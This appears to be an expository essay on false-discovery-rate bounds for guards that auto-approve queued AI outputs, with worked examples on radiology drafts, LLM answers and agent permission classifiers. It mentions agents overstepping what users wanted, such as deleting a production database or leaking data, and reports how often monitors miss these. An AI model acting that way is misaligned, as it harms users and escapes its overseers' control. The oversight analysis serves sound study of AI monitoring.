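# What a bound on the expected share of wrong approvals promises for a batch of automatic decisions

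## Queues, guards and wrong approvals

The false discovery rate is the average share of wrong results among those that a statistical procedure declares to be real findings. Statisticians devised it for studies that run many tests at once. Researchers have since applied it to programs that approve some items in a queue without human review and leave the rest to a person. In that setting, it is the average share of approvals that are wrong, and a suitable procedure can hold it below a level that the operator picks in advance, such as 5%.

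### A queue of drafts

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) work through a case from radiology. A vision-language model, which takes an image and writes text about it, drafts a report for every X-ray scan. Doctors should see only drafts that agree with what a human expert would have written, but nobody knows which drafts do until an expert has read the scan. The guard, the program that controls release, must approve each draft or defer it to a radiologist before anyone knows whether it agrees.

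The guard relies on a risk score for each draft. Gui and colleagues train a small separate model to predict how well each draft will match the expert's report, and a poor predicted match means a high risk. The guard approves the drafts whose risk is below a threshold, so the difficulty is choosing that threshold.

Suppose 200 drafts are waiting and 20 of them are bad, meaning that a correct review would not have approved them. The guard approves 120 drafts and defers 80. If 6 of the 120 are bad, those 6 are wrong approvals, and the wrong share of the batch is 6/120, or 5%. The other 14 bad drafts go to the radiologist, who can correct them. If the guard had approved nothing, the wrong share would count as zero. The hospital never learns how many approvals were wrong, because finding out would require a full review of the approved drafts, which the guard is meant to avoid.

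Over four mornings the wrong share might run 5%, 0%, 9% and 2%, an average of 4%. The expected wrong share is the average over endlessly many such repetitions, each with a fresh queue and also a fresh set of the past data that fixed the threshold. With V for the number of wrong approvals and R for the number of approvals, the wrong share (statisticians call it the false discovery proportion, FDP) and its expectation (the false discovery rate, FDR) are

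$$\mathrm{FDP}=\frac{V}{\max(R,1)},\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}]\le\alpha .$$

The operator chooses the target level α. A guard that averages 4% wrong approvals meets a target of 5%, even if the share reaches 9% one morning.

The base rate is the fraction of all incoming items that are bad, here 10%. One morning's 200 drafts may contain 13 bad ones or 27, but if a hospital released every draft unread, about 10% of its releases would be wrong in the long run. The guard must halve that share to meet a 5% target. The calibration set consists of past items with known correct labels, for instance 1,000 old drafts that experts have already checked, about 100 of them bad. The guard compares a new draft's risk score with the scores of these bad drafts. If only 2 of the 100 scored as low as the new draft, bad drafts seldom score that low. A conformal p-value expresses this comparison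 as a single number.

The comparison is fair only if the old and new drafts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. When one new draft is added to the 1,000 old ones, each draft then has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having the lowest risk score. Random draws from one unchanging stream meet this condition, but a calibration set made up only of reports that doctors had complained about would not.

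All of this assumes the labels are right, and they may not be. In their question-answering experiments, Gui and colleagues count an answer as acceptable when a measure of its word overlap with a reference answer reaches 0.3, so the bound limits the share of answers with low overlap, which is not quite the share of false answers. Labels are harder to settle for the actions of AI agents (systems built on language models that run commands, edit files and call outside services). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewer personas and judge 125 proposed actions, most of them hard cases. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Because the personas were simulated, these figures are only a stand-in for human disagreement, but an operator still has to decide whose verdict defines a bad approval before a bound on bad approvals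 means anything.

### From discoveries to approvals

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) addresses scientific studies in which researchers use one body of data to answer many questions. Each question has a null hypothesis, a default claim such as "this treatment is no better than the old one", which the researcher rejects if the evidence against it is strong enough. A researcher who tests 100 true null hypotheses at the usual 5% level will reject about 5 of them by chance. The standard remedy of the time was to limit the probability of even one false rejection, but this requires very strong evidence on every question, so researchers miss real effects.

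They proposed instead to limit the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections. They took the word "discovery", meaning a rejected hypothesis, from a 1989 paper by Sorić. One of their examples is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. Limiting the chance of any false rejection to 5% yields three discoveries. Limiting the expected proportion of false rejections to 5% yields those three and a fourth, lower mortality.

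The translation to a queue takes "this item is bad" as the null hypothesis.

| In a scientific study | In a queue |
|---|---|
| True null hypothesis | Bad item |
| Rejection, or "discovery" | Approval |
| False discovery | Wrong approval |
| False discovery proportion | Wrong share |
| False discovery rate | Expected wrong share |

The null hypothesis is that a draft is bad, so the guard approves a draft only when there is enough evidence against that, and a draft with an unclear score goes to the radiologist. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, worked out the statistics for hypotheses like this one, which concern the unknown outcome of a particular item, whereas classical hypotheses concern a fixed fact about the world. One of their applications is a healthcare system that filters out low-risk patients and leaves the others for careful human evaluation.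 The aim there is to limit the proportion of high-risk patients among those filtered out.

The hospital would rather have a limit on the wrong share of this Monday's batch than on the expected share. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred that too, but they show why no procedure can deliver it in every case. If all 200 drafts are bad, a single approval makes the wrong share 100%. The best a guard can do with such queues is to approve something in at most 5% of them, which keeps the average wrong share at 5% or less.

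Part of the original reasoning for this kind of bound does not apply to automatic approvals. Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind, among other uses, the screening of chemicals for drug development, where a false discovery wastes some laboratory work before the next round of tests exposes it. An approved radiology report gets no further round of checks. They also argued that a wrong rejection does less damage the more rejections there are, which is sensible when 15 outcomes contribute to one verdict on a treatment. It is much less sensible when an agent deletes a production database, since 500 harmless commands on the same day do not make up for the loss. Jin and Candès consider counting errors reasonable if mistakes on the selected items would do similar harm. Radiology drafts of one type roughly meet this condition, but a queue that mixes edits to scratch files with changes to live systems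 does not, so an operator would do better to split such a queue before asking for a bound.

### How agent guards decide now

Guards for AI agents mostly handle actions one at a time rather than in queues. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them pause at run time to ask a person for approval. Most of the 15 ask about a single command or call. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in its default mode at the time, asked before every shell command, Manus before every terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions before every call to an outside service. They found only one system, the academic IsolateGPT, that lets a person approve a bundle of related operations in one decision. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code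 change.

An agent usually needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so a single agent rarely builds up a queue. Queues form where work can wait, as with drafts, answers and finished code changes, or where many agents run at once and send their requests to the same place.

Some deployed systems now rely on a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe, although Wang and colleagues also wrote that none did. OpenAI's *Auto-review* replaces manual approval with a separate reviewer agent when its coding agent Codex tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally runs. Anthropic has a similar feature called auto mode, and announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that it was the default for new sessions on several plans.

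Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mechanism and gives error rates. File reads and other actions that cannot change anything pass without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. A classifier judges everything else, one action at a time, in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter biased towards blocking. Actions it flags go to the second, where the model reasons at length before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

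The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in order to interrupt users less often. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but then wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

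The 17% miss rate, the fraction of bad actions that the classifier approved, rests on about nine of 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. Converting the miss rate into a wrong share, the fraction of approved actions that are bad, requires a base rate of bad actions, which Anthropic's post does not give. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are bad. The classifier approves 17 of the 100 bad ones and about 9,860 of the good ones, for a wrong share of 0.17%. If 20% are bad, the same classifier has a wrong share of about 4%. Both the miss rate and the block rate measure past performance, and neither comes with a proven limit for the next batch of actions.

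### The limits of the reviewer

The argument for letting a guard approve some commands is that people who must approve every command become less likely to stop a dangerous one as the prompts add up. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are surely for harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval. To learn more, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

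This is a vendor's study of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so people may well be more careful with their own files. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Users also find ways to stop the prompts altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run nearly anything.

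Turan built a small model in which the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable on the 45th item and 20% reliable from the 65th on. Turan ran the model on the 125 agent actions. When the guard sent all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through; when it sent 64% of them, 42% did. Sending more than 64% made the outcome worse. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers. The percentages are also high partly because the guard is weak on hard cases. But the experiment with the testers points in the same direction, and if reviewers become even slightly less reliable as volume grows, that is a reason not to send them easy items.

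A guard can set its approval threshold in a more principled way when the queue is long. If it handles a single item, it can only compare the score with a threshold that somebody fixed beforehand, often by intuition. Given 200 items and a calibration set, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to derive the threshold from the data, so that the expected share of wrong approvals in the approved group stays within a stated limit. The operator only has to choose that limit, and on Monday the radiologist reads 80 drafts instead of 200.

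Eighty drafts is still more than three times the capacity of Turan's reviewer at C = 25. The bound limits errors among the approvals but not the number of deferrals. Gui and colleagues say their method enforces the error level strictly and only then approves as many good items as it can. That number depends on how well the risk score separates good drafts from bad ones. With a poor score, the guard can meet a 5% target by approving almost nothing, which leaves the radiologist to review nearly the whole queue.

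## From risk scores to an approved batch

A risk score only ranks the drafts, because a score of 0.2 may mean low risk in one scoring model and high risk in another. To turn this ranking into a list of approvals, Jin and Candès convert the scores into conformal p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the whole queue at once.

### The conformal p-value

Let n be the number of calibration items, and let s be the risk score, low for items that look safe. The conformal p-value of queue item j is

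$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration items } i \text{ with } s_i\le s_j\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator is the number of bad old items that looked at least as safe as the new one, plus 1 for the new item, which may itself be bad. The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero. In the hospital example, 2 bad drafts among the 1,000 old ones scored at least as low as the new draft, so the p-value is 3/1,001, or about 0.003.

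Jin and Candès define a broader family of p-values in which good calibration items can also count. They recommend a "clipped" score because it lets the guard use its full error allowance and approve more items. This score moves every good item to the far end of the ranking, so that only bad items count. Gui and colleagues use the clipped score for their radiology drafts. A randomised variant multiplies the 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, mainly to break ties.

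Everything else rests on one property. For any t between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{item } j \text{ is bad and } p_j\le t)\le t.$$

To see why, we can pool the new item with the n old ones and rank each bad item by the number of bad items, itself included, that score at least as safe as it does. At most r bad items can have rank r or lower. Since the items are exchangeable, the new item is no more likely than any other to be one of these, so its chance of being one is at most r/(n + 1). If the new item is bad, its p-value is exactly its rank divided by n + 1.

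This property limits the chance that a new item is both bad and has a low p-value. A textbook p-value meets a stricter condition, which here would mean that bad items get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Jin and Candès point out that their p-values need not meet this condition. Suppose 29 of 99 calibration items are bad. A new bad item is equally likely to take any of 30 ranks among the bad items, and five of those ranks give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so its chance of getting one is 5/30, or about 17%. Multiplying this by the chance that a new item is bad, about 30%, gives a 5% chance that a new item is both bad and has such a p-value.

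### Ten items in a queue

Suppose the guard approves every item whose p-value is at most t. Each of the m items in the queue has a chance of at most t of being bad and approved, so the expected number of wrong approvals is at most mt. If the guard approves k items, mt/k is a cautious estimate of the share of approvals that are wrong. This estimate is at or below the target α when t is at most αk/m.

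The Benjamini–Hochberg rule makes this as generous as it can be. The guard looks for the largest k for which at least k p-values are at most αk/m,

$$k^*=\max\{k:\ \#\{j:\ p_j\le \alpha k/m\}\ge k\},$$

and approves those items. If no k qualifies, it approves nothing.

This example uses a queue of ten items, a target of 10%, and the 99 calibration items, of which 29 are bad. The limit αk/m is 0.01 for k = 1, 0.02 for k = 2, and so on up to 0.10 for k = 10. The last column of the table gives the same items a different p-value, explained in the next part.

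| Item | Bad calibration items at least as safe | p-value (divide by 100) | Limit αk/m | Bad-only p-value (divide by 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.267 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.667 |
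| 9 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.000 |

The fifth p-value, 0.03, is within its limit of 0.05. The sixth, 0.08, is above its limit of 0.06, and each later p-value is also above its own limit. The guard approves items 1 to 5 and passes the other five to a person. At a cut-off of 0.03, the cautious estimate of the wrong share is 10 × 0.03 / 5, or 6%. Adding item 6 would raise it to 13%, above the target.

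A simpler rule might approve every item with a p-value of at most 0.10. It would also approve item 6, and so approve too many items. A fixed cut-off limits how many of the ten items are both bad and approved, but the share of approvals that are wrong also depends on the total number of approvals.

The rule takes the largest k that works, even if a smaller one fails. If items 1 and 2 had p-values of 0.02, k = 1 would fail because no p-value would be at or below 0.01. But k = 5 would still work, and the guard would approve the same five items.

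### Dividing by the bad items only

The p-value has a stricter version that ignores the good calibration items altogether. With n₀ bad calibration items it is

$$p'_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration items } i \text{ with } s_i\le s_j\}}{n_0+1}.$$

We call this the bad-only p-value, and the earlier one, which divides by n + 1, the full-set p-value. In the ten-item queue, n₀ is 29, so every count is now divided by 30 instead of 100, while the limits stay the same. The smallest bad-only p-value is 0.033, which is above the limits for k = 1, 2 and 3. At k = 4, the limit is 0.04, and only two of the required four items are within it. At k = 10, the limit is 0.10, and only five of the required ten are within it. No k works, so the guard approves nothing and a person reviews all ten items.

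That is a steep price, and what it buys is protection against queues with an unusual number of bad items. The bad-only p-value does have the textbook property: among bad items, it falls to t or below at most a fraction t of the time, however common bad items are. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, give the bounds that follow once the number of bad items in the queue is known. Write m₀ for that number. Then

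$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong share}\mid n_0,m_0]\le\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}\cdot\frac{m_0}{m}\cdot\alpha\quad\text{(full-set)},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong share}\mid n_0,m_0]\le\frac{m_0}{m}\cdot\alpha\quad\text{(bad-only)}.$$

In the example, the full-set bound is m₀/30. If three of the ten items are bad, the expected number at a base rate of about 30%, the bound equals the 10% target. It rises to 17% if five are bad and 33% if all ten are. At a base rate of 30%, about 15% of ten-item queues have five or more bad items. The full-set guard still meets the 10% target on average because queues with one or two bad items offset these. With bad-only p-values, the bound is 5% for five bad items and 10% for ten, so it never exceeds the target.

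If the calibration set and the queue come from the same stream, the bad-only bound's extra protection is mostly unnecessary, because both have the same mix of good and bad drafts on average. The protection matters when the share of bad drafts changes. If a hospital installs a new scanner and that share doubles, the bad-only bound still holds, provided the new bad drafts get scores like those of the old ones, but the full-set bound is not guaranteed to.

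A full-set p-value is the bad-only p-value multiplied by (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1). Using full-set p-values with target α is therefore the same as using bad-only p-values with the looser target α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), which in the example is 33% instead of 10%. This looser target is the central step of Conformal Labeling, the method of Huang and colleagues, who present it as a correction to Jin and Candès's procedure. But if that procedure uses the clipped score, the correction cancels out and the two methods approve the same items.

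### Why the bound holds

The argument for the limit αk/m is not yet a proof. It treated the cut-off as fixed, but the guard chooses k after looking at the p-values, which all depend on the same calibration set. Jin and Candès complete the proof by working out how the p-values depend on one another. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a shorter proof using e-values.

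Let L be 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one. An e-value for item j is a number E computed from the data that is never negative and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_jE_j]\le 1.$$

A large e-value is evidence that the item is good. For instance, if an e-value can only be 0 or 20, the chance that the item is bad and still gets a 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The guard finds the largest k for which at least k items have E ≥ m/(αk), and approves those items. There will be exactly k of them, since one more would have allowed a larger k. For an approved item, αkE/m is at least 1, so putting that quantity in place of the 1 in the count of wrong approvals can only make the count larger:

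$$\text{wrong share}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\ \text{approved}}L_j\ \le\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j\cdot\frac{\alpha k}{m}E_j\ =\ \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_jE_j .$$

The k has cancelled, so the bound holds even though the guard chose k after seeing the data. When we take expectations on both sides, each of the m terms on the right is at most 1, so the expected wrong share is at most α. If the guard approves nothing, the wrong share is zero and the bound still holds. This step uses only that e-values are not negative and that each one satisfies its defining inequality, so the items in the queue can depend on each other in any way.

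What remains is to produce such e-values, and this is where exchangeability comes in. For yes-or-no errors, Bai and Jin's construction gives item j the value

$$E_j=\frac{(n+1)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{s_j\le T_j\}}{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration items with } s_i\le T_j\}},$$

where the symbol **1** is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The cut-off T is the highest score at which the estimated wrong share, with item j counted as bad, is still within α. Suppose item j really is bad. The calculation then treats it just like any bad calibration item, so T would stay the same if item j and a calibration item swapped places. Say that B bad items in the pile of n + 1 lie at or below T. Each of those B would get the value (n + 1)/B if it were in the queue in place of item j, and every other item would contribute nothing. The values add up to n + 1 across n + 1 items, an average of 1. Because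 the items are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected contribution is at most 1. If item j is good, L is 0 and it contributes nothing anyway.

In the ten-item queue, T falls just short of the fifth-safest bad calibration item. Four bad calibration items lie below it, so each approved item gets 100/(1 + 4), or 20. The bar for k = 5 is 10/(0.1 × 5), which is also 20, and the five deferred items get 0. The e-values pick out the same items as the p-values did, and Bai and Jin prove that for yes-or-no errors this always happens. So the short proof also covers the procedure of Jin and Candès. (L may also take values between 0 and 1, which lets an operator grade the harm of a mistake.)

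The bound depends mainly on exchangeability, a weaker assumption than independence. Jin and Candès show that exchangeability holds when the calibration set is drawn at random from a fixed pile. A hospital with a backlog of 1,200 drafts could therefore have experts check a random 1,000 and use the guard to decide on the other 200, even though those draws are not independent.

The risk score also has to be fixed before the calibration items are used, so Gui and colleagues split their labelled data, training the score on one part and calibrating on the other. If the scoring model were trained on the calibration items, it would fit their labels and give the bad ones high scores. A new bad item, which was not in the training data, would look safe by comparison and get too small a p-value. Jin and Candès also warn against using the calibration data to choose the definition of a bad item. The proof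 does not require the score to be good or the data to follow a particular distribution.

### Too few calibration items, or too few bad ones

The smallest full-set p-value an item can get is 1/(n + 1), when it looks safer than every bad calibration item. To approve k items the guard needs k p-values of at most αk/m. Even in the best case, then, 1/(n + 1) must be at most αk/m, which gives

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

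In the ten-item example this minimum is k = 1, so it has no effect. A hospital with 200 drafts, a 5% target and 1,000 calibration items can approve either no drafts or at least four. With only 100 calibration items, the minimum rises to 40. If fewer than 40 drafts look safer than all the bad calibration items, the batch has to include drafts with larger p-values, which raises the minimum further.

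A longer queue does not help. Dividing both sides by m shows that the guard must approve at least a fraction 1/(α(n + 1)) of the queue or nothing at all. If α(n + 1) is below 1, it can never approve anything, so a target of 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration items before the first approval is possible. For bad-only p-values n₀ replaces n in the formula, and the minimum is correspondingly higher. (The randomised variant can dip under 1/(n + 1) by luck, which softens the limit a little.)

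Another problem is that when bad items are rare, the guard can approve the whole queue regardless of the scores. No full-set p-value can exceed (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1), the value an item gets if it looks riskier than every bad calibration item. If this maximum is at most α, all m p-values are within the limit for k = m, so the guard approves every item. In the ten-item example, this would happen with nine or fewer bad calibration items instead of 29.

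This is consistent with the promise, because if 1% of items are bad, approving everything gives an expected wrong share of 1%, below a 5% target. But a guard installed to catch that 1% would catch none of it. If 10 of 1,000 calibration items are bad, the largest full-set p-value is 11/1,001, about 0.011, so a guard using full-set p-values with a 5% target approves every item, however bad its score. The smallest bad-only p-value is 1/11, about 0.09, which is above 0.05, so a guard using that version approves nothing. Both guards satisfy the promised bound with the same data, scores and target.

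The guard reliably approves the whole queue only when the base rate is clearly below the target, because the number of bad calibration items varies from one draw to the next. At a base rate of 4% and a target of 5%, about 94% of calibration sets of 1,000 items contain few enough bad ones for the guard to approve everything. For sets of 100 items, the share is about 63%.

In an extreme case reported by Huang and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote solutions to the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval+ benchmark, and only one was wrong, an error rate of 0.61%. They drew 100 problems for calibration and left 64 as the queue. With a target of 1%, they looked at the draws in which the calibration set contained no error. The p-values in these draws are random numbers, since there are no wrong solutions to compare with, yet the guard approved all 64 solutions.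 The average wrong share in these draws was 1/64, or 1.56%, which is above the target, because an error that is not in the calibration set must be in the queue. The bound still holds on average over all draws, because in the other draws the error is in the calibration set and the wrong share is zero.

An operator can make the scores matter again by setting the target below the base rate, but then the minimum on k becomes a problem. With 1% bad items and a target of 0.5%, the guard needs 1,999 calibration items before it can approve even a tenth of the queue. Experts have to check all of them, and only about 20 will be bad items that the guard can use for comparison. I expect this labelling work to be the main practical obstacle for rare and serious errors, the kind that worries people most about AI agents.

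### Tests on language-model outputs

In early tests from 2024, Gui and colleagues had OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, two small language models that are long out of date, answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection. For each answer, the researchers generated 19 more to the same question and measured how well the answers agreed, along with other signs of confidence. They then trained a simple predictor to compute the score from these features. They used 100, 500 or 2,000 labelled questions, with 30% for calibration and the rest for building the predictor. Each queue held 500 questions, and they repeated the experiment 500 times at targets from 5% to 95%.

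The average wrong share stayed within the target throughout. At high targets it levelled off at about 50% for OPT-13B and below 25% for LLaMA-2, because the guard then approved every answer and the wrong share equalled the model's base rate of wrong answers. At a 5% target, the guard approved about half of LLaMA-2's good answers and almost none of OPT-13B's. For comparison, the researchers also had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was right, and approved answers whose estimate was above 100% minus the target, such as 95% for a 5% target. These estimates were too high, so the wrong share exceeded the targets, and this method also approved fewer of the good answers.

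Whether a few hundred labelled examples are enough, as Gui and colleagues conclude, depends on the target. With 100 labelled questions, only 30 are left for calibration, and at a 5% target the guard would have to approve either at least 323 of the 500 answers or none. With 2,000 labelled questions, the minimum is 17.

They also tested drafts of chest X-ray reports, again averaging over 500 runs. The share of approved drafts that were wrong stayed within the target, but the guard approved a smaller share of the good drafts than it had of the good trivia answers. A draft counted as good if a labelling program found it agreed with the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. An approved draft could therefore be wrong about two findings without counting as an error.

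Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling more broadly and with newer models. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a wide range of school and university subjects) and MedMCQA (medicine), with 1,000 calibration items, and mathematics problems from MATH-500 and MATH-L5, with 300. They repeated each test 1,000 times, and the table shows some of the averages. "Bad overall" is the share of approvals that would be wrong if the guard approved everything.

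| Test and model | Bad overall | Target | Wrong share, full-set | Good items approved, full-set | Good items approved, bad-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.4% | 10% | 9.9% | 31.8% | 15.1% |
| MMLU, Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 10% | 10.0% | 82.9% | 12.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 5% | 4.9% | 94.8% | 0.1% |
| MATH-L5, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.9% | 5% | 5.0% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
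| MATH-L5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0% | 5% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 0.04% |

With full-set p-values, the average share of wrong approvals is almost exactly the target, as the theory predicts. An operator who picks a 10% target should therefore expect about 10% of approvals to be wrong on average, with no safety margin, unless bad items are so rare that the guard approves everything.

The last two columns show how much yield is lost by protecting against an unusual mix. The comparison mostly measures the difference between the two p-values, although Huang and colleagues present it as a gain over existing practice. On MMLU, the bad-only version had an average wrong share of just 1.6% against a target of 10%, because its bound shrinks along with the base rate. On MATH-500, its yield was only 0.1%. About 20 of the 300 calibration answers were bad, so the smallest p-value without randomisation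 is 1/21. To approve anything from a queue of 200, the guard would then need 191 answers that looked safer than every bad calibration answer. The researchers used the randomised variant, which is presumably why the yield was not zero.

The last row shows the effect of the score's quality. DeepSeek's model made fewer mistakes on MATH-L5 than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the guard approved far fewer of its good answers. The score in these tests came from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and it evidently separated right from wrong less well for DeepSeek. With the same kind of score and a target of 2.5%, the guard approved 27% of Qwen's good answers on MATH-L5. This rose to 95% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and used the level of agreement as the score. Part of the improvement came from better answers, since the majority answer was wrong less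 often (6.2% against 8.9%), but most of it must be due to the score. The average wrong share was within the target both times. Jin and Candès show that with large samples the ideal score ranks items by their actual probability of being bad, so estimating that probability better leads to fewer deferrals.

Huang and colleagues also tried skipping the p-values and raising the cut-off until 5% of the approved calibration items were bad. In most tests, this kept the wrong share below the target but approved fewer good items than Conformal Labeling. For DeepSeek on MATH-L5, the wrong share was 5.95%, above the 5% target, while the guard approved only 9% of the good answers. This shortcut has no proof behind it, and the operator would have had no warning of the overshoot.

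A bound on the whole queue does not carry over to each part of it. In the MMLU tests, the overall wrong share was within 10%, but it was higher for questions on machine learning. Running the procedure separately for each subject fixed this, but every subject then needs its own calibration items. A thousand items split evenly over ten subjects leaves 100 for each. With 100 items and a 5% target, the guard must approve either at least a fifth of a subject's queue or none of it.

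These experiments are weaker evidence for the bound than they look. The researchers split one fixed collection at random into calibration items and queue, which makes the two exchangeable, so the average share of wrong approvals had to stay within the bound unless there was a mistake in the code. The yields are more informative because no theorem determines them. The experiments don't test whether tomorrow's queue will resemble last month's calibration set. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which relies on random audits to cope with changing workflows, therefore treats Conformal Labeling as a method for a queue from an unchanged source.

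The published figures are also averages over hundreds of random splits, whereas a hospital has one calibration set and one queue of reports. Gui and colleagues write at one point that their guarantee implies a fraction 1 − α of the approved reports will match an expert's reading, but their theorem covers only the average. Their TriviaQA plots do shade one standard deviation on either side of the mean. Huang and colleagues report means without spread in their main tables, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a single run may exceed the target, and their appendix shows that single runs often do.

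## Why a single batch can fall above or below the bound

A guard can meet a 5% target exactly and still exceed 5% in almost half of its batches, because the target applies to an average. Jin and Candès define this average over new calibration sets as well as new queues.

In practice, a hospital has experts label 1,000 old drafts once and then uses them for queue after queue. If D stands for the calibration set, we can take the average in two steps:

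$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong share}]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong share}\mid D]\,\big].$$

The inner average is taken over different possible queues, with the calibration set held fixed. If the incoming drafts stay the same in kind, this is the hospital's own long-run average. The outer average is taken over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, and only this average has to stay below 5%. One hospital's long-run average can be 6.5% if lower averages at hospitals with other calibration sets offset it, and that hospital's results on individual mornings will scatter around 6.5%.

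The share of wrong approvals can vary widely between batches and still average out to the target. Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, describe a procedure whose wrong share is 20% in half of all trials and which finds nothing in the other half. Trials without findings count as zero, so the average is 10% and the procedure meets a 10% target. Yet it does badly in every trial, because it either doubles the intended share of errors or finds nothing. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, instead construct limits that hold for the batch at hand.

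### Batches without approvals

The example depends on counting empty batches as zero, which is reasonable from the hospital's point of view, since an empty batch releases no bad report. A doctor who sees only the released reports has no use for the empty mornings and would rather know the average over the others. Statisticians call this average the positive false discovery rate (pFDR). With V wrong approvals among R approvals,

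$$\mathrm{pFDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\,\Big|\,R>0\right],\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=P(R>0)\cdot\mathrm{pFDR}.$$

In Basu and colleagues' example, the pFDR is 20% and the chance of at least one finding is one half, so the FDR is 10%.

The FDR and pFDR are nearly equal for a guard that approves something in almost every batch. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, found this in simulations where real effects were numerous or strong. When real effects were few and weak, many runs produced no discoveries, and the pFDR was high.

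A small calibration set can have the same result. With 100 calibration drafts, a 5% target and a queue of 200, the guard must approve at least 40 drafts or none, so it may well approve none on most mornings. If it approves drafts on one morning in four, a 5% bound on the expected wrong share allows an average of 20% on those mornings, which is the target divided by the fraction of mornings with approvals (5% / 0.25). The hospital can calculate this without checking any labels, because it can see how often the guard approves anything.

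### Queues with only bad items

Bounding the pFDR instead would not work when every item in the queue is bad, because the pFDR is then 100% for any guard that ever approves anything, however rarely. The FDR of such a queue equals the probability that the guard approves anything, as Lim (2026) notes in *Almost Controlled*, and a guard can keep that probability low.

The limit on how often the guard approves something in an all-bad queue depends on which p-values it uses. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 calibration drafts include 100 bad ones and the target is 5%. With bad-only p-values, the guard approves something in at most 5% of all-bad queues. With full-set p-values, the limit is 5% × 1,001/101, or nearly 50%.

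All-bad queues hardly ever arise by chance if drafts go wrong independently at a rate of 10%, but a single fault can produce them. Suppose a scanner fails on one morning in ten and spoils every draft, while on all other mornings every draft is good. The calibration drafts come from many mornings, so about 10% of them are bad. Suppose also that the scores of the spoiled drafts vary independently, like those of the old bad drafts. A guard with full-set p-values may then approve something on up to half of the failed mornings, which is 5% of all mornings. The wrong share is 100% on those mornings and zero on all others, so its average stays within the 5% target. With bad-only p-values, such failures would occur on at most 0.5% of mornings.

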